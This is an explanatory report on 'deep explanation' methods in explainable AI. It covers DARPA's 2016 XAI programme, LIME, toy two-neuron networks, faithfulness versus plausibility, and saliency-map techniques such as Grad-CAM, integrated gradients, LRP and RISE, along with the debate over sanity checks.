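# Deep explanation methods in explainable AI

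## What deep explanation is and how it differs from other approaches

Deep explanation is a family of methods that explain what an artificial neural network does by working with its internal parts. Some methods examine those parts in a trained network. Others change the network's design to make it easier to read, or train a model to describe its workings in words. These methods belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. The term "deep explanation" comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA presented deep explanation alongside two other strategies. One uses models simple enough to read. The other, model induction, treats the system as a black box and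 infers an approximate account of it from its inputs and outputs.

The difference between looking inside and watching from outside is easiest to see on a network small enough to work out by hand.

### A network of two neurons

A neural network is a mathematical function built from basic units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a learned number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

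Take a network, A, with two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons in the middle and one output. The first neuron has a weight of 1 on x1 and 0 on x2, so it computes ReLU(x1). The second has the opposite weights and computes ReLU(x2). The output is their sum:

A(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

For the inputs 2 and 3, the two neurons output 2 and 3, and the network outputs 5. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Neurons at the same stage form a layer. The middle layer's list of activations, here (2, 3), is the network's representation of the input, the form in which the next stage receives information about the input. A deep network has several of these middle layers, called hidden layers, in a row.

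Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Training sets the weights using gradients. A gradient is how much an output changes when some other number changes slightly. At (2, 3), raising x1 by 0.01 raises A's output by 0.01, so the gradient with respect to x1 is 1. At (−1, 3), the same increase doesn't change the output, because ReLU turns both −1 and −0.99 into 0, so the gradient is 0. During training, an algorithm calculates the gradient of the network's error with respect to each weight, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody picks the weights by hand, so no designer can explain what any one of them is for.

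### Why a list of weights is not an explanation

For network A, the weights are the explanation. This stops being true very quickly. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, give a formula that predicts an apartment's rent as 2.1 × area + 0.6 × bedrooms + 500, which anyone can read. Then they send the same two inputs through two hidden quantities:

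z1 = 0.4 × area + 0.8 × bedrooms − 232

z2 = 1.4 × area + 2.8 × bedrooms − 500

rent = 0.2 × z1 − 0.4 × z2 − 125

They argue that the pattern is now much harder to see. The second version multiplies out to −0.48 × area − 0.96 × bedrooms + 28.6, so the rent falls as the apartment gets bigger. This is presumably an accident of made-up numbers, but it supports their point, because it takes a minute of working by hand to find even though every coefficient is visible. If the formula had ReLUs between the layers, it couldn't be multiplied out into a single linear formula at all, because which terms drop to zero would depend on the input.

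Real networks are also enormous. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) cites ResNet, a popular image classifier of the time, which has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. The paper judges an explanation by its completeness, meaning how accurately it describes the system's operation, and its interpretability, meaning whether a person can understand it. A printout of every weight and operation is perfectly complete but almost impossible for a person to understand. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) reaches the same conclusion about printing out all the weights and activations, which it compares to dumping a computer's memory at every instruction.

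Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made a reasonable case that the difficulty is not only one of size and that better tools may not solve it. Researchers could inspect any weight or activation in an image classifier and still could not say how it told a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording attributed this to compressibility, or how far a system can be reduced to a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. A network that handles a complicated world has to store many details, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and these cannot be reduced to a few rules. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that for some networks no short account exists. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience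 on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that a satisfying description is not guaranteed, but that it seems reasonable to expect one shorter than the full list of weights and activities, which is the least that research on deep explanation requires.

### DARPA's call of August 2016

DARPA published its call on 10 August 2016. It had formulated the programme in 2015, and the research ran for four years from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

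The problem DARPA named arose partly from the success of machine learning. Early AI systems reasoned by logic over symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps as raw material for an explanation. But these systems were expensive to build and broke easily on real-world problems. Machine learning worked much better, by building internal representations that no person had written. DARPA wanted explanations for the people who have to rely on such systems. It gave two examples of users who don't build neural networks professionally: an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to follow up a recommendation from a data-mining system, and a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous vehicle on later missions.

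DARPA offered its three strategies as examples of the range of approaches and expected there to be others. Interpretable models covered alternative kinds of machine learning that produce more structured models from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules or a diagram of causes and effects. DARPA assumed that these models are usually somewhat less accurate, which other researchers dispute. Model induction meant experimenting on any model from the outside. Deep explanation meant modified or hybrid deep learning techniques that would learn features and representations that are easier to explain, or would include a way to generate explanations.

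Under that last heading, DARPA listed four approaches. Engineers could choose the training data, layers, loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and other design settings to make the network easier to understand. Researchers could visualise what a network's layers respond to, as some had already done with deconvolutional networks, which project activations back onto the pixels of an image. They could associate a network's nodes with concepts, so that a particular neuron would stand for an item in a scene. Or they could use image-captioning techniques to train a second network to write explanations of the first.

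The fourth route is unusual because, as DARPA noted, the second network could produce its explanations without anyone identifying what the first network's features mean. A method can therefore count as deep explanation on DARPA's terms while leaving the original network about as hard to understand as before.

### Model induction: how LIME works

DARPA's example of model induction was LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had introduced a few months earlier. LIME explains one output at a time and requires only the ability to run the model.

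Suppose a classifier has labelled a message as being about atheism. LIME first splits the message into pieces that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are patches of similar pixels. It then makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of pieces missing, runs the classifier on every copy and records the outputs. Copies close to the original count for more than copies that have lost most of their content. Finally it fits a linear model to these records, with one number per piece and a cap on how many pieces may have a number other than zero. If f is the classifier, g the simple model and π(z) the closeness of an altered copy z to the original, LIME looks for the g that makes this sum as small as possible within the cap:

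Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The numbers in g are the explanation. A large positive number means that the piece pushed the classifier towards the label.

Model induction can reveal flaws that don't show up in an accuracy score. The atheism classifier in the LIME paper was right on 94% of held-out test messages, but LIME showed that for one message it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. LIME worked here even though the classifier was not a neural network. The main attraction of model induction is that the same procedure works on any system that takes inputs and gives outputs.

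Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged several limits. The pieces may be unable to explain the model's behaviour; if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches will explain why. A straight-line fit can also be poor when the model's behaviour bends sharply near the input, although LIME can measure how poor. They considered the method fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The method was also slow on large networks at the time, taking around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image classifier.

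### Two networks with the same outputs

Now take a second small network, B. It has a single hidden neuron with a weight of 1 on both inputs:

B(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2)

A and B both output 5 for the inputs 2 and 3. They agree whenever neither input is negative, because both then add the inputs. They differ at (−1, 3), where A outputs 0 + 3 = 3 and B outputs ReLU(2) = 2.

Here is what a LIME-style probe would record at each of those points, if removing an input means setting it to zero:

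| Inputs kept | A at (2, 3) | B at (2, 3) | A at (−1, 3) | B at (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| x1 only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (2, 3), the fitted model is the same for both networks, attributing 2 to x1 and 3 to x2, and it describes their outputs without error. But it doesn't show that A sets negative inputs to zero and then adds, while B adds the inputs and then sets a negative sum to zero. Anyone who looks at the weights can see this difference and predict that the networks disagree at (−1, 3) without running either one there. Experiments on the internals also show the difference. At (2, 3), switching off A's first hidden neuron reduces the output from 5 to 3, while switching off B's only hidden neuron reduces it to 0.

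Probing from outside can reveal the difference if the probe is in the right place. With a probe at (−1, 3), the fit for A is 0 and 3, still without error. For B, with all four probes weighted equally, the fit is about −0.33 and 2.67, with visible error. This difference is easy to find when there are only two inputs. But a photograph has thousands of pixels, so nearly all possible inputs are untested, and the argument for looking inside is mostly about those inputs. How often looking inside helps in practice is a separate, empirical question.

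*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a less contrived pair than A and B. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it over every pixel draws a picture, and that picture is the network's entire behaviour. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search in which networks evolved without a fixed target. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent, the usual method, to draw the same skull. Each neuron's activations also form a picture, so the researchers could look at all of them. The evolved network had a fairly orderly internal structure. In the trained network, related information was scattered across separate pieces, and things that should have been independent interfered with each other. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved network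 was far better at producing meaningful variations of its image.

This is a stronger case than A and B because testing every input would not tell the networks apart. But the researchers acknowledge that it is a toy domain, and their suggestion that large models have the same internal disorder is a hypothesis.

### Three questions about the internals

The small networks also show that "explain the network" can mean more than one thing.

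In both A and B, x1 contributes 2 to the output at (2, 3) and x2 contributes 3. The gradient with respect to each input is also 1 in both networks, even though computing it uses each network's own weights. So a method can use a network's internals and still miss the difference between A and B if it is designed only to identify which parts of the input drove the output.

The two networks differ in what they represent. A's hidden layer keeps the two inputs separate, as long as neither is negative. B's hidden layer holds only their sum, so (2, 3) and (1, 4) are identical from that point on.

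An explanation of how a network computes its result describes the steps between layers. Network A cuts off values and then adds them, while network B adds the values first and then cuts off the sum. Knowing what each layer holds helps explain these steps but doesn't describe them.

Gilpin and colleagues divide the field similarly. They separate explanations of a network's processing, which they compare to explaining a program's execution trace, from explanations of its representation, which they compare to explaining a program's data structures. The representation category matches the question of what a network represents, and they divide it further by whether a method studies whole layers, single neurons or directions that combine many neurons. The processing category covers the other two questions, but most of the methods they list there deal with the input, either by marking the parts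 that mattered or by fitting a simpler stand-in model. Tracing the steps of a computation differs enough from this to deserve its own category.

Their third category, networks designed to produce explanations, describes a way of building a network, and such a network might help with any of the three questions. Their processing category includes both LIME and methods that use the internals, because their scheme sorts methods by what an explanation is about, while DARPA's sorts them by where the information comes from.

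### A strict sense and a broad one

Writers disagree on what deep explanation covers. In the strict sense, it means only networks modified to explain themselves. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defined it as modified deep learning techniques that learn explainable features. Gunning was DARPA's programme manager, and these were his slides presenting the call to prospective applicants. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly refers to hybrid systems that combine deep learning with other methods. *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process* (2019) goes further by treating deep explanation as something engineers do before training. It therefore places its own method, which analyses the activations of a trained network, outside all three of DARPA's strategies.

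In the broad sense, deep explanation is any explanation that draws on a network's internals, whether or not anyone redesigned the network first. DARPA's own list supports this reading, since it includes visualising layers and attaching concepts to nodes, which both work on an existing network. The practice of DARPA's teams supports it too. Sheh and Monteath describe some teams as inspecting networks after training and others as building the explanation into the training. The nearest modern equivalent may be the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic methods in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024). Intrinsic methods redesign a network or analyse its inner workings, while extrinsic ones, such as LIME, approximate its behaviour from outside. This report uses "deep explanation" in the broad sense from here on.

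Even so, the boundary between deep explanation and other approaches is blurry. Charles River Analytics led one of the programme's eleven development teams, which worked on CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning). *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) starts from the observation that anyone with full access to a network already has a causal model of it, because every neuron is a variable that they can set to any value to see what follows. That model is correct, but it doesn't help anyone to be told that a certain numbered neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian.

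They therefore looked for larger units. At several depths in an image classifier, they inserted an autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations in a simpler code and rebuilds them from it. They trained each autoencoder to leave the classifier's final answer unchanged and to use a code whose parts were mostly inactive and covered smooth areas of the image. They then ran images through the classifier while switching off each part of the code with a probability of 0.1, and recorded the effects further along in the classifier. Finally, they fitted these records with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it.

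For a pedestrian detector, the result was a ranking of parts by their average causal effect on the output. The top one scored 0.175. One that appeared to pick out a person's outline scored 0.097, and one that appeared to pick out feet scored 0.0007, so feet seem to have hardly mattered. (The labels "outline" and "feet" come from people looking at example images.)

All of this reads and manipulates internals, so it counts as deep explanation. But the user receives an approximate model that the team inferred from experiments, and Gunning and Aha label the approach "Causal Model Induction" in their 2019 progress report, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The project later moved further toward model induction. Druce and colleagues describe a causal model for a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. This is clearly model induction, because the model's variables run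 from the state of the game, such as the number of enemies, straight to the system's actions, with no internal parts in between.

The same team's system for the Atari game Amidar played well, but the explanations they generated for its moves made no sense. After much debugging, they changed the game slightly, for instance by removing enemies, and the system's scores collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule, so there was little to explain.

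### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be wrong about the network and still persuade people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

An explanation can be faithful without being convincing, and the reverse. A full printout of a network's weights is faithful but convinces no one. A second network that has learned from explanations written by people, DARPA's fourth route, is likely to produce explanations that are convincing but unfaithful, because its training rewards it for resembling what a person would write and may not require the sentences to reflect the first network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees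 a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible result, worse than giving the judge no explanation.

Asking users cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but none of the highlights would accurately describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and should play no part in tests of faithfulness.

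Faithfulness also requires more than matching outputs. When Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME locally faithful, they mean that the simple model's outputs track the real model's near the input in question, which is more precisely called fidelity. LIME's explanation of networks A and B at (2, 3) has perfect fidelity to both but omits the one way they differ. Access to the internals may help a method do better but doesn't guarantee it, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" as strictly as any other.

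Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the true explanation to compare against. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. The two skull-drawing networks produce matching outputs with different internals, so this rule would penalize a method for correctly reporting the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption without defending it. They also doubt that any explanation short enough to be useful will be strictly faithful, since shortening loses information, and they call for measures of degree that show whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*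 (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only measure it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can change from one task or model to the next.

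## Tracing a decision back to parts of the input

People often first want to know which parts of the input drove a network's decision. For images, researchers usually answer with a saliency map, a picture that shows how much each part of the image mattered to the output. Most methods that use a network's internals make these maps in roughly the same way. They run the network forwards on the input, then send a signal back through the layers to the pixels. They differ in what the signal is and in what each layer does to it.

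Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s. A convolutional layer slides many small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded at each position. Many of these networks also use max-pooling, which shrinks a map by keeping only the largest number in each small region.

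### Running a network in reverse

DARPA's example of visualising a network's layers was the deconvolutional network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it on an image classifier to find out what had set off a particular activation. They ran an image through the classifier and recorded where the maximum was in each pooling region. They then picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and undid the layer in three steps:

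1. Unpooling puts each number back where the maximum had been.
2. Rectification passes the result through a ReLU, because the classifier's own activations are never negative after this stage.
3. Filtering applies the layer's filters again, flipped vertically and horizontally, to estimate what the layer below had sent up.

They repeated this for each lower layer until they reached the pixels. The resulting picture resembles a small piece of the original image, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out.

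The image patches that most strongly activated one map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but these reconstructions showed that the map responded to grass in the background rather than the objects in front. The reconstructions also exposed design faults in a leading classifier of the time, so Zeiler and Fergus shrank its first-layer filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4. The redesigned network left the right label out of its top five guesses for 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.1% for the original.

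As a check, they slid a grey square across the image and watched how the network responded. When the square covered the region that the reconstruction had picked out, the activation dropped sharply. They illustrated this with only three images, but it does test the method, because it compares the reconstruction with the effect of changing the input.

### Plain gradients

A deconvolutional network starts from an activation somewhere inside the classifier. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the output, the score that the network gives to a class such as "dog". If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would show how much it mattered. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image I₀ it behaves approximately like one, and the weights of that approximation are the gradients:

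S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The map gives each pixel the absolute value of its gradient, or the largest of the three values if the image has three colour channels. The method takes an image and a class, runs a single backward pass, and produces a map of where a small change to the image would change the class score most.

Simonyan and colleagues also proved that this is almost the same computation as a deconvolutional network. The two treat filtering and pooling identically and differ only at the ReLUs. The gradient stops wherever a neuron's input was negative on the way up. A deconvolutional network ignores this and stops the signal wherever the signal itself is negative on the way down. Guided backpropagation, which comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), applies both rules. Suppose three ReLUs received −1, 2 and 3 on the way up, and the signals arriving from above are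 4, −5 and 6:

| Method | Signals passed down |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, −5, 6 |
| Deconvolutional network | 4, 0, 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0, 0, 6 |

Guided backpropagation tends to give cleaner pictures, but their values are no longer the gradient of the network's output, so it is less clear what they measure.

Plain gradient maps are noisy, and the noise comes from the network. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed a classifier successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

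### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) stops the backward signal at the last convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose this layer because they expected its neurons to respond to meaningful things such as object parts, and because its maps still show where in the image those things are.

The method takes an image, a class and that layer's activation maps A¹, A² and so on. It computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every number in every map, and averages these gradients over the Z positions in each map to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

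αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i,j), summed over all positions (i,j)

map = ReLU(Σ αₖ × Aᵏ), summed over all maps k

Take a layer with two 2 × 2 activation maps, [1, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 2; 0, 0], where the semicolon separates the rows. Let the average gradients be 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is

0.5 × [1, 0; 0, 0] − 0.25 × [0, 2; 0, 0] = [0.5, −0.5; 0, 0]

and the ReLU turns this into [0.5, 0; 0, 0]. Only the top left lights up. The top right counted just as strongly against the class, but in the finished map it looks the same as the bottom row, where nothing happened. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the evidence in favour of a class, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. The averaging also loses information. A position can light up even if the gradient there is zero, as long as the average over the whole map is positive.

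Grad-CAM's advantage is that its maps depend on the class in question. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer", while Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal for each. But Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. For the VGG classifier, which takes images 224 pixels wide, a map has only 14 × 14 cells, enough to locate the cat but not to show why the network classified it as a tiger cat. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied the two kinds of map together, and the result, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the cat's stripes.

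### Integrated gradients

Gradients can also miss an input that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so a gradient map attributes none of the output to x, the only input.

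Their solution, integrated gradients, needs a second input, the baseline x′, to stand for the absence of information. For images this is usually a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance each input has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives x a contribution of 1, the whole change in the output. The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

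The choice of baseline affects the attributions. An input feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, so with a black baseline, black pixels get no credit even if the network relied on their being black.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients by listing properties that any good method should have, because every experimental test they could think of failed to separate a bad explanation method from a badly behaved network. They proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. This result is weaker than it sounds because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues also mention an alternative from economics that averages over many paths. If a network outputs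 the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the alternative gives half to each. They call the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

Integrated gradients is required to satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same explanation. This requirement is sensible for explaining how the output depends on the input, but a method that satisfies it can never detect that two such networks reach their answers differently. Integrated gradients uses a network's internals only as a convenient way to calculate gradients.

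### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the output score as a fixed amount to share out. The output neuron starts with all of it. Each neuron then divides its share, or relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed, and this continues down to the pixels. Samek and colleagues give one common rule for the division. Leaving out constant terms, the relevance R of a neuron j in the lower layer is

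Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼ × (wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ × (wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)] × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼₖ is its weight on neuron k in the layer above, and w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The setting γ favours positive contributions.

Suppose a neuron receives activations of 2 and 1 with weights of 3 and −2, so its own activation is 6 − 2 = 4, and its relevance is also 4. With γ = 0, it passes down relevance of 6 and −2. With γ = 1, it passes down 4.8 and −0.8. Both pairs add up to 4, so no relevance is lost, but the maps would differ even though the network is the same. Practitioners have to choose γ, and they often use different rules for different layers.

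LRP depends on the details of a network's layers, so it can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect, since the difference between the maps may come from something unimportant. That difference could in principle reflect a real difference in how the networks work, but the maps alone don't show whether it does.

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with integrated gradients and with occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square. On VGG-16, LRP produced 204 explanations per second, integrated gradients 5.8 and occlusion 2.4. They also measured how the score fell as they removed pixels in order of importance. With integrated gradients, it fell fastest at first, then stalled. One picture of a dog lost most of its score after they removed 10% of the pixels, although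 it looked almost intact. They concluded that integrated gradients finds the pixels the network is most sensitive to, but not the whole pattern it uses. Four of the paper's five authors had helped to invent LRP, but the fault is easy to see in the dog example.

### Maps that use only inputs and outputs

A map can look just like these without using the internals at all. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides random parts of an image and records how the class score changes. It makes each mask by switching the cells of a 7 × 7 grid on or off at random, enlarging the grid with soft edges and shifting it by a random amount. With N masks M₁ to M_N, a pixel p gets the score

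S(p) = 1/(E[M] × N) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(p)

where f is the class score, I ⊙ Mᵢ is the image seen through a mask, Mᵢ(p) is how much of the pixel the mask lets through, and E[M] is the average of that. In words, a pixel's score is the average class score over the masks that left it visible.

For networks A and B from the previous section, there are four masks, one for each combination of kept inputs. At (2, 3), RISE gives x1 a score of (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 and x2 a score of (5 + 3)/2 = 4 in both networks. DARPA's programme partly funded RISE, but in DARPA's terms it is model induction, like LIME.

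Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE did at least as well as methods that use the model's internals. They removed pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's score as it fell, with a smaller area being better. On the ResNet50 classifier, RISE scored 0.108 and Grad-CAM 0.123. This test probably favours RISE, since RISE also makes its maps by hiding pixels and watching the score. But RISE also did well on a test of whether a map's brightest point fell on an object that people had marked. It beat every internal method in the comparison with VGG16, though with ResNet50 it came slightly behind the best one, Grad-CAM's predecessor CAM, at 88.9% against 90.6% on one dataset.

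On this evidence, access to a model's internals lets a method identify which pixels mattered faster, but not more accurately. RISE ran VGG16 4,000 times and ResNet50 8,000 times for each map, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward one.

### The sanity checks of 2018

Most of these maps look plausible, but that doesn't show that they explain the network's decisions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, until none of the original weights remain. The second trains a new copy of the network on the same images with shuffled labels. The copy memorises the labels but can only guess on new images. In both tests, a map that explains what the original network learned should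 change a great deal.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the maps still matched the originals fairly well, ignoring the signs of their values. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately.

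Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no trained model. They explained the resemblance for a network with one layer of filters. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the neurons around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear whatever the weights are. Integrated gradients also multiplies gradients by the input (minus the baseline), so the image itself shows through. Adebayo and colleagues cited a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks seem to partly reconstruct the input. If so, some of the clarity of DARPA's first example came from the photograph and not from the classifier.

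The first reply came before this paper, in response to a workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, traced the workshop paper's result for their method to two choices: it ignored signs, and it counted pixels that are always zero. In pictures of handwritten digits, nearly 80% of the pixels are black, and with a black baseline they all get zero for any network, which makes any two maps look alike. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. Their objection was correct, and the later paper reported results both with and without signs. But people look at these maps as pictures, and the bird was still visible in them.

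Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed guided backpropagation's failure to the choice of test images. If a picture contains one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, and then an accurate method should give similar maps for both. They built tasks where this couldn't happen. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so it passed. They took this as a reason to doubt the test as much as to restore confidence in the method, since a test that every method passes can't be used to choose between them.

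Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made the most damaging reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that a map of pure noise does extremely well on the test, because maps score well when they stop resembling the original. This favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. They also showed that randomizing only the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. When they measured how well maps predicted the effect of covering parts of the image, guided backpropagation and LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

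Five of the six people who wrote that reply had also co-written the original LRP paper, and LRP scores badly on the randomisation test, but their mathematical point about noise holds regardless. Their argument about lower layers is less complete, because Adebayo and colleagues also randomised every layer and guided backpropagation's maps still hardly changed. Those maps probably mix the structure of the image with some information about the network, and ordinary photographs make the two hard to separate. Nobody in this dispute questioned that an explanation of a network must depend on the network. The test can identify methods that fail this requirement but can't rank the rest.

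All of these experiments used older kinds of network. Transformers, which underlie today's language models and many image models, divide an input into pieces and repeatedly mix information between them. Integrated gradients works on any network with gradients, and RISE works on any network. LRP needs a rule for each type of layer, and researchers have added rules for the mixing step. The scores from 2018 don't establish how faithful these methods' maps are for transformers.

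*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to HiT, an image transformer designed to produce readable maps. The maps changed a lot when the weights were randomised, and the paper concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. Given Binder and colleagues' result, that conclusion is too strong, because noise would also have changed a lot. Testing HiT's own maps also doesn't show how well Grad-CAM or integrated gradients would work on an ordinary transformer.

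### What a map leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful map answers a narrow question. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, developed several new mapping methods and then found that they gave real users little help in complex cases, although they were good enough to reveal biases in simple ones. One of Fel's two proposed reasons is that maps show where a model looks without showing what it perceives there. (The other is that the models themselves don't reason enough like people.)

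Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to examine why a ResNet50 classifier detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggested that the training data might have contained few black sheep. That is a sensible guess, but the map doesn't show it. The network may have responded to the dark colour, the texture of the coat or the shape of the head. These are all in the same place, so the map would look much the same in each case.

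Maps also don't show what the network did with the features it detected. At (2, 3), plain gradients and RISE each give the same map for network A as for network B. So do integrated gradients (with a baseline of zero) and LRP, which both give 2 and 3 for each network. Each map is correct by its method's definition, but none shows the order of the steps, which is where the two networks differ.

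## Naming what single neurons respond to

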